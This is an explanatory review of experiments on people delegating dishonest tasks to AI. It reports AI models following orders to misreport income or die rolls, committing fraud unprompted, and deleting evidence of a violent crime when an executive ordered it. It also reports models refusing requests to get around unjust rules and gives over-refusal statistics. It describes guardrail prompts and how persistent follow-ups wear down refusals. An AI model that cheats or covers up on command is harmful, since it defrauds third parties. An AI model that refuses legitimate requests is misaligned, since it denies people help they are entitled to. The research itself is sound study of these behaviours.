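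Study 4 used the tax game described earlier, in which 35 per cent of declared income went to the Red Cross. This time the requests differed slightly. On average, the 695 participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. Because each person instructed both agents, the researchers could detect even this small gap reliably. For every dollar earned, the Red Cross would receive about seven-tenths of a cent less under the instructions to the machine. Köbis and colleagues point out that a gap this size could still matter to a tax authority, and if it held across a whole country, revenue would fall by about 2.5 per cent.

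But neither the human raters' nor GPT-4's ratings showed a clear difference between the instructions for machines and those for humans. The difference appeared only in what participants later said they had intended. The researchers also excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited because their instructions made no sense. Most of them had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to do things like apply the tax. The evidence that people ask machines for dishonesty they would not ask of another person is therefore weak, though there is much better evidence that they ask machines for dishonesty they would not commit themselves.

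Even if people treated human and machine agents alike, machines could still lead to more cheating by making it easier to delegate. Suppose someone gives human assistants ten tasks a year and asks for something dishonest in one of them. If AI makes it easy to delegate 100 tasks, that person would make ten dishonest requests at the same rate. Machines also carried out fully dishonest requests far more often than human agents did.

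Some commercial software is more like the dial than like a conversation. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program that its maker, RealPage, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued RealPage over the program, alleging a price-fixing scheme. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of an Airbnb host who would probably never gather the neighbours to agree on higher rents, but might readily use a pricing algorithm that has the same effect. These cases don't show what the users wanted, since a landlord can turn on pricing software with no idea that it does anything improper. This also makes it easy for a landlord who does suspect something to deny it.

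### Doing it oneself, or hiring a cheat

After trying all three ways of reporting, 74 per cent of participants in each of Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future. Honest people were the most likely to say so, but most of those who cheated did too. This counts against the idea that people are eager to have machines cheat for them.

These tasks were short and easy, however, so delegating them saved almost no effort. A tax return can take a whole weekend, and someone who would rather report their own die rolls might still be glad to delegate it. They would then face the temptation to cheat only because they wanted to save time. Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers always let people do a task themselves, or even make that the default. This would help most with tasks that people don't mind doing.

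A principal can also get a dishonest result without giving a dishonest instruction, by choosing an agent with a reputation for dishonesty. Some clients, for example, pick an accountant because their friends got surprisingly large refunds. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose among agents after seeing each agent's past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

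This is closer to choosing a product than anything else in these experiments, and unlike the car surveys, it measured actual choices. The choice is also hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because ten honest rolls come up all sixes only about once in 60 million attempts, so an agent with that record is obviously cheating. The main experiments show what people want from their own machines, but none asked participants which agents they thought other people should use, so they provide only half the evidence needed to establish a self-other asymmetry.

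In the Max Planck interview, Nils Köbis, the other lead researcher, argues that market incentives favour compliant assistants, because a system that gets results by bending the rules may attract more users than one that refuses to bend them. People's choice of agents supports his argument when they can see which assistant cheats. In practice, buyers would probably have to learn this from other customers.

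Köbis proposes that regulators require records of what people tell their machines, and limit vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. Records would make the intent to cheat clear if a user wrote a rule to report every die roll of one as a six, but they would often prove little when the instruction was vague. As Rahwan points out, a log may show that a user asked a machine to maximise their profit, but not whether this was a veiled order to cheat.

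Limiting goal-only instructions would remove much of the reason for delegating, which is to name a goal and leave the rest to the machine. A taxpayer who had to specify every line of the return might as well fill in the form. An assistant could instead accept the general goal but ask a direct question when something was doubtful, such as whether the taxpayer wanted to leave out the cash from weekend repair work and file a false return. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that the words "false return" would matter more than a detailed account of what the software was about to do.

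## How often machines carry out dishonest orders that people refuse

When Köbis and colleagues passed their participants' instructions on to other people, those people fully carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the orders to cheat as much as possible. Language models given the same orders carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates describe older models.

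### Paying people to obey

In Study 3, each of the 390 principals had written one text for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The researchers then recruited 975 more people as agents. Each agent received four texts, saw ten die rolls for each, and reported the rolls on the principal's behalf. The principal's bonus depended on these reports.

The agents had a financial reason to obey. The researchers picked one of each agent's four texts at random and paid the agent five cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted, up to 50 cents. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so if the principal wanted all sixes, honest reports would earn the agent 10 cents instead of 50. Since each text had a one in four chance of counting, honesty cost the agent 10 cents on average. About half the human agents still refused such orders.

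Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent of the orders to cheat fully, and the other three models each carried out 98 per cent. These rates come from only 55 orders, but the gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

Differences in wording can't explain the gap in compliance between GPT-4 and people. Principals might have written more bluntly to a chatbot than to a person, which would make their orders easier to follow, so the researchers also gave people the texts meant for chatbots and gave GPT-4 the texts meant for people, without telling either whom the principal had been addressing. GPT-4 still carried out the orders to cheat, and many people still refused them. People probably didn't fail to comply through inattention either, because they nearly always followed instructions to report honestly.

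The experiment may still understate how readily people obey at work. The agents were strangers to the principal and gave up a few cents by refusing, whereas a junior accountant who refuses a partner's request might lose their job.

### The tax game

Study 4 repeated the comparison with the tax game, in which principals chose how much of their earnings to declare and 35 per cent of that amount went to the Red Cross. A principal who earned E dollars and declared D of them therefore kept

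E − 0.35D.

A false declaration, unlike a false report of a die roll, took money from a charity that participants said they strongly supported. Economists have used versions of this game for more than 40 years, and behaviour in it resembles how people pay real taxes.

This time 869 people acted as agents. They could earn up to a dollar for declaring roughly what the principal wanted. The table gives the results for the 145 instructions whose writers wanted the agent to declare nothing.

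| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| AI models | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and models were completely honest equally often. But many people hid only some of the income, while models that didn't declare all of it nearly always declared none.

This makes the difference in money smaller than the difference in obedience. If agents who declared part of the income declared half of it on average, the Red Cross would receive about $55 of every $100 in tax due under these orders through human agents and about $37 through models. The charity would lose only about 1.4 times as much through models, although they would obey more than twice as often.

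Both kinds of agent obeyed less often in the tax game than in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models were more cautious because tax evasion breaks a well-known social norm, while misreporting a die roll is an unfamiliar offence.

Principals who wanted to hide only part of their income often failed. Human agents declared all of it in 57 per cent of these cases and models did in 61 per cent, perhaps because many of the instructions only hinted at cheating. A vague request may ease the principal's conscience, but the agent may take it literally.

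When principals asked them to declare the full income, models did so 94 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for people.

### Combining requests with compliance

Suppose 100 principals each delegate one task, and 25 of them order full cheating. At the rates above, human agents would carry out about 6 of those orders in the tax game and about 10 in the die-roll task. The models would carry out about 15 and 24, respectively, or about 2.4 times as many in both tasks.

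Fewer principals than this actually ordered full cheating. About 14 per cent of instructions did so in the die-roll task and 10 per cent in the tax game. At those rates, people would commit about 3 to 6 dishonest acts and models about 6 to 13.

In general, if principals delegate n tasks, a share r of their instructions order full cheating, and agents carry out a share c of those orders, the number of fully dishonest acts is

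n × r × c.

The number of tasks delegated could matter more than how often the agent obeys. The person in the earlier example orders cheating in one task out of ten, and AI leads them to delegate 100 tasks a year instead of ten. Human agents who comply 40 per cent of the time would commit 0.4 dishonest acts a year over ten tasks, while a machine that complies 95 per cent of the time would commit 9.5 over 100 tasks. A machine that refused as often as people do would still commit 4, ten times as many as the human agents.

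### Telling a model not to cheat

A *guardrail* is an instruction or trained restriction meant to stop a model from carrying out harmful requests. Köbis and colleagues tested three written guardrails on all four models. A general message reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A task-specific message added that misreporting the die roll or the income is dishonest. A prohibitive message told the model that it was "not permitted" to misreport them under any circumstances.

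The researchers placed some messages at the *system level*, in the background instructions that a company gives a model and that users normally don't see. They placed the others at the *user level*, at the end of the principal's own text.

The prohibition worked best at the user level. In the die-roll task, the user-level prohibition was the only guardrail that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from carrying out most of the orders to cheat. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with any of the six guardrails. In the tax game, every user-level message made the models mostly honest, except that the milder messages were not enough for Llama 3.3. The task-specific reminder had no clear effect in the tax game at the system level. Most guardrails reduced cheating without eliminating it.

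The prohibition worked better at the user level, which is surprising because developers generally expect system-level instructions to have more influence. One possible reason is that a prohibition at the end of the principal's text looks like the principal's own final instruction. A model that obeyed it might still have been following what the principal appeared to want. In that case, the prohibition would have worked by changing the order, without making the model more willing to refuse one.

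The remedy is also hard to use. As Zoe Rahwan points out in the interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, somebody who wants a machine to cheat has no reason to add a sentence forbidding it. A company could add the sentence automatically, as the researchers did, but it would need to know what the user might lie about. The maker of a tax program can forbid false income figures, but the maker of a general assistant would need separate prohibitions for expense claims, product reviews, insurance forms and every other occasion for a lie. A general reminder would cover them all, but general reminders were less effective. Developers can also train fixed limits into a model, so that nobody has to add the right sentence.

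### How models respond in 2026

Newer models refuse many plain requests to break rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 versions of models such as GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 with messages from invented users who wanted to get around a rule. When the rule was fair and properly applied, the models gave usable help 4.2 per cent of the time, but Grok-4 did so 33.5 per cent of the time.

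Each of those users asked only once, and models can become more willing to help when users persist. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from naive questions about publishing a physics theory to outright academic fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked once. But when the user continued with simple replies, such as asking to hear more, every model eventually helped with at least some requests.

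Claude models were the most resistant in that test. Alexander Alemi, one of the two people who conceived it, works at Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 produced material usable for fraud about 1 per cent of the time in a similar test, compared with more than 30 per cent for Grok-3. Pattison and colleagues, who are university philosophers, also found Claude and Gemini better than the other models at considering whether a rule deserved to be followed.

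Models can obey an employer's order even when it would help cover up a serious crime. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models that were monitoring staff messages at an invented company, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete everything the employee had written that day. The models did so in 105 of 160 trials, ten per model. Twelve models complied at least half the time, while the other four, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never did. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee every time.

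Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also one of the models that carried out 98 per cent of the orders to lie about die rolls. A model that refuses to cover up a violent crime may therefore still help with the petty dishonesty that most users are likely to ask for, such as padding an expense claim. Tests that involve serious crimes are a poor guide to how a model will handle these requests.

Some models also commit fraud without an order. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) turned real American court cases into 159 scenarios in which a model could mislead someone but was never told to. In one, the model could describe product tests as "independent" although the company had paid for them. Across 20 models, the overall fraud rate was 3.0 per cent when the model advised a user, 14.7 per cent when it drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4 per cent when it acted on the user's behalf. Individual models' rates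 ranged from almost zero to more than 40 per cent. The models hid facts more often than they misstated them.

In these scenarios, a prompt to obey the law reduced fraud and a prompt to maximise profits increased it, so the dial between accuracy and profit is more relevant to current AI than its simple program suggests. A user who asks only for profit may get a fraudulent result without ordering one. Given the rise from 3.0 to 21.4 per cent, a tax assistant that gives sound advice about declaring cash income might still leave out some of that income when it files the return itself.

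These tests differ too much from the die-roll and tax experiments to show how far compliance has fallen since 2024. Average compliance rates can also be misleading, because users refused by one assistant can switch to another. The most permissive assistant that is easy to access may therefore matter more than the average.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would carry out no dishonest ones, but it would be useless. *Over-refusal* means refusing requests that a model ought to help with. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models in which the safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

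Pattison and colleagues studied a less obvious kind of over-refusal. Most of their invented users wanted to evade a rule that was unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or had a compelling reason for an exception. For example, a user might want to get around a housing policy that discriminated against families. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. When the researchers excluded every case in which helping might require dangerous knowledge, the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the remaining requests.

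The models often discussed why a rule might not deserve obedience and then refused anyway. More permissive models were not necessarily better at telling good rules from bad ones. Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent of requests to evade bad rules, but also with a third of requests to evade good ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 11 per cent of requests to evade bad rules.

The researchers kept only cases where a reasonable person would immediately see that the rule was unjust. Real requests are rarely so clear, and a model usually has only the user's account. The participant who told an agent that taxes are theft would presumably have described the tax as an unjust rule. If a model helped everyone who made such a claim, tax evaders would soon learn to make it.

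People also refuse too much. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), human participants and AI agents decided whether to collect data from websites. Without a reminder of the law, people held back on 48.9 per cent of the sites that prohibited it, but also on 38.9 per cent of the sites that didn't. With reminders, they held back on up to 65.1 per cent of the sites that prohibited it. Some AI agents responded much more strongly to reminders, and Claude's rate of compliance with the prohibitions rose by 85 per cent. A clear statement of the law may therefore change a model's behaviour more than a person's.

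Over-refusal matters most when few users are dishonest. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers use an assistant and 20 of them want to hide income. If the assistant refuses 95 per cent of the dishonest requests and 5 per cent of the honest ones, it will turn away 19 cheats and 49 honest taxpayers, so more than two-thirds of its refusals will be mistakes.

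## Who is blamed when a machine carries out an unethical order

When people can see that someone explicitly ordered a machine to do wrong, they mostly blame that person. They blame the machine more if the person asked only for a good result and the machine chose an illegal way to get it. Being blamed is one of the drawbacks of giving an unethical order, so a client who can blame the software for a false tax return has less reason to want software that files an honest one.

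### Handing the choice to another person

Much of the evidence on shifting blame comes from experiments with human agents. In the three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) summarises the usual explanation that the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

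Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether other people also excuse the principal. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could either give everyone five points or keep nine, give nine to the second player and leave one for each of the two receivers. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

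When the first player chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from that player. When the first player delegated the choice to a second player, who chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second.

Delegating also gave first players the highest expected score, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The share of first players who delegated was 17 per cent when receivers could not punish and 56 per cent when they could. In a ten-round version, receivers did not become stricter about delegation with experience, and first players delegated more often in the later rounds.

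In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 when the first player had chosen the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the first player's punishment by more than a third, even though nobody can sensibly blame a die.

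To explain who gets the blame, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people look at how much each player raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Let p₀ be that probability before the principal acts and p₁ the probability afterwards. If the agent then chooses the unfair outcome, the principal's share of the responsibility is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

and the rest belongs to the agent. In the main experiment, about 39 per cent of groups could expect an unfair split before anyone had acted. Delegating raised this only to 40 per cent, because most second players chose fairly. The first player's share was therefore about 2 per cent. Receivers were stricter than that, as the first player bore about a quarter of the punishment, but the measure still predicted punishment better than explanations based on unequal payments or the players' intentions.

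The first player in these experiments could not tell the second what to do. When a principal can give orders, this measure assigns the principal more responsibility the more obedient the agent is. Suppose an unethical act would almost never happen without an order, so that p₀ is close to zero. A principal who gives the order to a person who obeys such orders 40 per cent of the time bears 40 per cent of the responsibility. That share rises to 98 per cent if the order goes to a language model that obeys 98 per cent of the time, as several did in the die-roll task.

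### Agents with no power to refuse

People don't always reason this way. They also excuse principals who act through someone powerless. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011), in which a player with $10 to share could instead take up to $10 from an intermediary, who recovered that amount before sharing anything with a recipient. If the player took all $10, nothing could reach the recipient, but observers punished that player less than one who had simply kept the $10.

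In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Hill (2015) objected that participants in such games might see nothing wrong with an unequal split, so taking money away from someone might not measure blame. Hill instead had people read about a legislature that left a decision to a government agency, and asked them directly how much blame each deserved. They blamed the legislature significantly less than when it had brought about the outcome itself, even if the agency had no power to change the outcome. Software that can't refuse an order might protect its user from blame in the same way.

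Using an intermediary can also increase the punishment a decision-maker receives. In *Shifting Blame?* (2018), Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced the split. Spokespeople tended to express regret, while decision-makers more often explained why the split was necessary, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A company that has its chatbot apologise for an unfair decision might provoke the same reaction.

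### When a machine makes a mistake

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine agents in a German laboratory. In the study, 149 people solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the agent was another person, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to perform about as well as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units (four euros).

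The table gives the average change in the chooser's pay after a wrong answer had cost the other participant the bonus.

| | Agent was a person | Agent was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser relied on their own answers | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| Chooser relied on the agent | +8.26 | +12.96 |

Participants on average rewarded choosers even after a failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Delegating to a person made little difference to the reward, but delegating to a machine raised it by 4.43 units, more than chance would easily explain. Feier and colleagues concluded that machines may help people avoid punishment.

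The evidence for a difference between machines and people is weaker than this suggests. The researchers compared delegating with not delegating inside each group, but did not directly compare the rewards for delegating to a machine with those for delegating to a person. Based on the reported spread of answers, the gap between 12.96 and 8.26 has a standard error of about 3.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants also didn't seem to expect machines to protect them. About 56 per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to the person, a difference that could also be due to chance.

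Nobody in this experiment gave an unethical order. The puzzles tested competence, the choosers gained nothing from a wrong answer, and those who delegated may have believed the agent would do better. Choosers who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate. The result may apply to a taxpayer whose software misreads a receipt, but it is weak evidence about one who tells the software to hide income.

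### When observers can see the order

An experiment by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), reported in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, is much closer to the second taxpayer's situation. In a die-reporting task, 600 principals told either a human or an AI agent how strongly to prioritise profit over accuracy. Inflated reports could cost a charity money. The AI agents were three language models.

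Purcell and colleagues' principals asked for more misconduct from AI agents than they asked of human agents, and the charity lost more when the agent was an AI. Earlier experiments in which people wrote instructions in their own words found little evidence that they asked for more dishonesty from machines than from people. Purcell and colleagues' principals instead set a priority between profit and accuracy, much like turning the goal dial, which may have made it easier to ask a machine for something they would hesitate to ask of a person.

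The researchers then gave 300 observers the chance to flag a principal's instruction. Flagging cost the observer money but transferred the principal's gain to the charity. The more unethical the instruction, the more likely observers were to flag it. It made no difference whether the principal had sent it to a person or an AI.

Principals made worse requests of AI agents, so observers flagged those requests more often. The extra flagging fully offset the extra harm from using AI.

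This is the best evidence on whether giving an unethical order to a machine protects the person who gives it from blame. The principals stood to gain from misconduct at the charity's expense, and the observers paid to act on their judgement. If using a machine were itself an excuse, observers should have flagged the same request less often when it went to an AI.

But the observers could see the instructions, which is unusual. Suppose that flagging an order undoes exactly the harm it caused, that observers see a share v of unethical orders, and that they flag a share f of those they see. The share of the harm that remains is then

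1 − vf.

If observers see only one order in ten, at least 90 per cent of the harm remains, even if they flag everything they see.

An accountant who is asked to hide income can refuse and can also report the request. If software replaces the accountant, there is no witness to the request unless somebody reads the software's records or the software itself can raise an alarm. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Purcell and colleagues support, can help only where someone is able to blow the whistle.

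### When the machine chooses the illegal means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied what the user told the AI to do. People in the UK and the US read about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts, then rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only told it to make money, and the AI decided to hack. In the third, the AI also chose the goal of making money, reasoning that money would increase its influence over society. About 50 people read each version.

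| What the user specified | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Making money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

The AI hacked the same bank accounts in all three versions, but participants blamed the user far more when the user had explicitly ordered the hacking. They blamed a user who had only asked for money about as much as one who had not asked for money.

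This pattern roughly fits the idea that people consider how much more likely each party made the harm. Telling an obedient AI to hack banks makes hacking very likely, while telling it to make money normally doesn't. In their own explanations, participants most often mentioned intention and foresight, followed by the AI's autonomy and the fact that it had broken a norm.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI explicitly ordered the hacking, participants gave the human about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. An AI that followed such an order from a human had received 47. The researchers suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and a machine as more controlled by its instructions.

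None of the versions had one human order another to hack, so the experiments can't show whether a user would have been blamed more or less for giving the order to a person. Purcell and colleagues provide better evidence, because their observers judged requests to both people and machines.

How an AI system is described also affects how much people blame its user. When the machine consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. Participants also blamed such a user less when the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, while their view of the AI barely changed. These additions did much less to reduce blame for a user who had explicitly ordered the hacking. That user received 93 points of blame when the machine had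 two parts.

These ratings had no consequences for the participants or for the AI, which received 74 points of blame. Feier and colleagues discuss what the philosopher John Danaher called a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but the machine that caused it is not a suitable target. They suggest that this gap may explain why, after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, local people attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers unconnected to the crash. Blaming a machine can therefore leave its user unpunished while someone else is harmed.

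### Taking an AI's advice and letting it divide money

Someone who acts selfishly on an AI's advice can try to blame the AI, even though they delegated nothing to it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked a representative sample of 633 Americans to judge people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some decision-makers had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. The evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

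Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a decision-maker who had kept everything without any advice. Advice to act selfishly reduced this by about a fifth, to 4.34 points, while ignoring advice to act generously increased it to 6.12.

Evaluators spent almost the same amount whether the selfish advice came from a human (4.35 points) or an AI (4.33 points), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point. When asked to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, they assigned human advisers about two points more than AI advisers on a 100-point scale.

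The decision-makers hadn't asked for selfish advice, so evaluators had some reason to be lenient. They might be less sympathetic to someone who questioned a chatbot until it recommended the selfish option. Courts have not treated AI as a complete excuse either. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice.

Letting an AI make a selfish decision may even look worse than making it oneself. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 2,658 people in the UK and the US. In the first, British participants rated how socially appropriate it would be to split £10 in each of 11 ways. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that a person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating,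 so they had a reason to report what they thought others found acceptable.

When the recipient had to accept an offer, participants rated it as less appropriate if it came from a language model than if the same offer came from a person, although the most common response was the same for both. When the recipient could refuse, participants thought it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a person's. They considered it equally appropriate for a machine or a person to reject someone's offer, so they did not object to machines in general.

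These ratings show less leniency than Feier and colleagues found, probably because the two experiments concern different kinds of decision. A wrong answer to a puzzle is a mistake, whereas a stingy split of £10 looks like a choice that somebody should have made personally.

People may disapprove of a machine's offer without blaming someone for using the machine. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compares games in which a participant's partner chose to delegate to a language model with games in which the model took over at random. Participants were about equally generous in both. When other players could not tell whether a person or the model was deciding, participants delegated about 41 per cent of their decisions to the model.

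### Feeling less responsible

How responsible a principal feels can differ from how much other people blame them. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied the principal's own sense of responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 per cent of participants still chose to do so, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did.

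Tontrup and Sprigman found that generally generous participants were more likely to involve ChatGPT than generally selfish ones. They argue that generous people have more discomfort to escape when they keep the money. Because participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, those who did may already have planned to give less, but the finding about generous people doesn't fit that explanation well. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it, although they may have adopted that view to justify what they were doing.

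If this interpretation is right, someone can sincerely care about ethics and still not want an ethical machine. Those whose consciences trouble them most would gain the most from a machine that seems to share the responsibility.

Other researchers have found less difference between machines and people. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared a decision with a machine as when they shared it with a person. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants may have felt less responsible simply because they had involved a helper, and a human helper might have had the same effect.

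### When a principal escapes blame

The person giving an order is most likely to escape blame if the order is vague, if nobody else sees it, or if the machine appears to have made its own decision. A taxpayer who tells an assistant to "minimise my tax" may benefit from all three. If the assistant leaves out some cash income, it looks to an outsider as if the user had an ordinary goal and the software chose an illegal way to achieve it.

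The participants who read about the hacking AI knew that the user had asked only for money. In real life, vague instructions make it harder to tell dishonest users from honest ones. People also cheated more with such instructions in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

The earlier condition for cheating, g > sc, can take blame into account. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers the order and holds the principal responsible, and let B be what that would cost the principal. A person then cheats if

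g > sc + qB.

Suppose a taxpayer could save $450 by hiding income. Asking an accountant to do it would cause discomfort that the taxpayer would pay $400 to avoid, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the accountant would report the request, which would cost the taxpayer $5,000. The expected cost is $900, so the taxpayer stays honest. Now suppose that giving software a vague goal instead reduces the discomfort to $100 and the chance of exposure to 2 per cent. The expected cost falls to $200, so the taxpayer cheats.

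With these numbers, the taxpayer would stay honest if only one of the two changes occurred. If the vague goal eased the taxpayer's conscience but the chance of exposure stayed at 10 per cent, cheating would cost $600. If exposure became less likely but the taxpayer had to explicitly ask for a false return, it would cost $500. A direct question about the omission could therefore prevent this fraud, even if nobody else saw the answer.

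## When programming a machine in advance makes people fairer

In experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, people who programmed a software agent to act for them offered strangers slightly more than people who dealt with the strangers directly, and were more willing to give up comfort for the common good. The researchers had expected the opposite. Gratch explains in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that earlier work on human go-betweens had suggested AI representatives might make people more selfish.

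### Splitting lottery tickets through an agent

Most of these experiments use two games. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer receives some money and offers part of it to a responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders usually refuse offers of about 20 per cent, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

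The *impunity game* has the same rules, except that the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder refuses. Refusing in protest therefore costs only the responder, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer anything.

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments with Americans recruited online. In Experiment 1, proposers divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery in each game. Some made their offers directly, while others programmed an agent to make them. In Experiments 2 and 3, participants were responders and received an offer of only two or three tickets. Those with an agent had filled in a table beforehand, stating whether it should accept each possible offer.

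Experiment 4 was a negotiation over the price, warranty and financing of a batch of mobile phones. Participants played the seller and could earn up to 760 points, which the researchers converted into lottery tickets. Sellers who failed to reach a deal got no tickets. The buyer's offers rose from 30 points to 140. Participants with an agent trained it by responding to three sample offers for each round.

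| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Acting directly | Through an agent | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | Tickets offered, out of 20 | 6.39 | 7.22 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 198 | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 300 | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 96 | Negotiations that ended in a deal | 44% | 23% | 4.6% |

The last column gives the share of the variation in people's behaviour that the way of acting explains, leaving aside the experiment's other factors. The effects are small to moderate. In the negotiation, sellers with an agent also made tougher final demands, averaging 484 points compared with 307 for sellers without one.

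Only Experiment 1 shows people giving more to others. The other three show people turning down bad deals, which economists count as fair because it upholds the norm of splitting equally. But refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing in the ultimatum game and helps nobody in the impunity game. A selfish seller might also demand more from a stingy buyer, although here doing so left more sellers with nothing. The evidence for greater generosity is therefore a difference of 0.83 tickets, about 4 per cent of the total. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

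However, proposers offered less when they believed they were dealing with another person's agent instead of the person. They offered agents 6.34 tickets on average and people 7.27, although a person would receive the tickets in either case. If this effect and the effect of using an agent oneself add up, a proposer who uses an agent to deal with somebody else's agent would offer about a tenth of a ticket less than one who deals with that person directly. The gain in generosity could therefore disappear once everyone has an agent.

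### Deciding before the offer arrives

Experiment 3 tested whether people needed an agent to become stricter about unfair offers. Some participants filled in the same kind of table as those with agents, but on their own behalf. Economists call this the *strategy method*, in which people state in advance what they would do in every possible case instead of responding to the one that arises. These participants accepted 46 per cent of the unfair offers, compared with 45 per cent among those who programmed an agent and 60 per cent among those who responded directly.

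Instructing another person in advance had the same effect as programming a machine. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), de Melo and colleagues had 145 responders either act directly, program an agent or give a human representative the same table of instructions. Those who acted directly accepted 53 per cent of unfair offers, compared with 37 per cent for those who programmed an agent and 38 per cent for those who instructed a person. Deciding in advance therefore seems to matter more than who or what carries out the decision.

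De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to plan for every case look for one rule that fits them all, and that social norms such as an equal split provide it. They cite a review by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which found that the strategy method increases both offers and refusals of unfair offers. But Brandts and Charness found no difference in two other games, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

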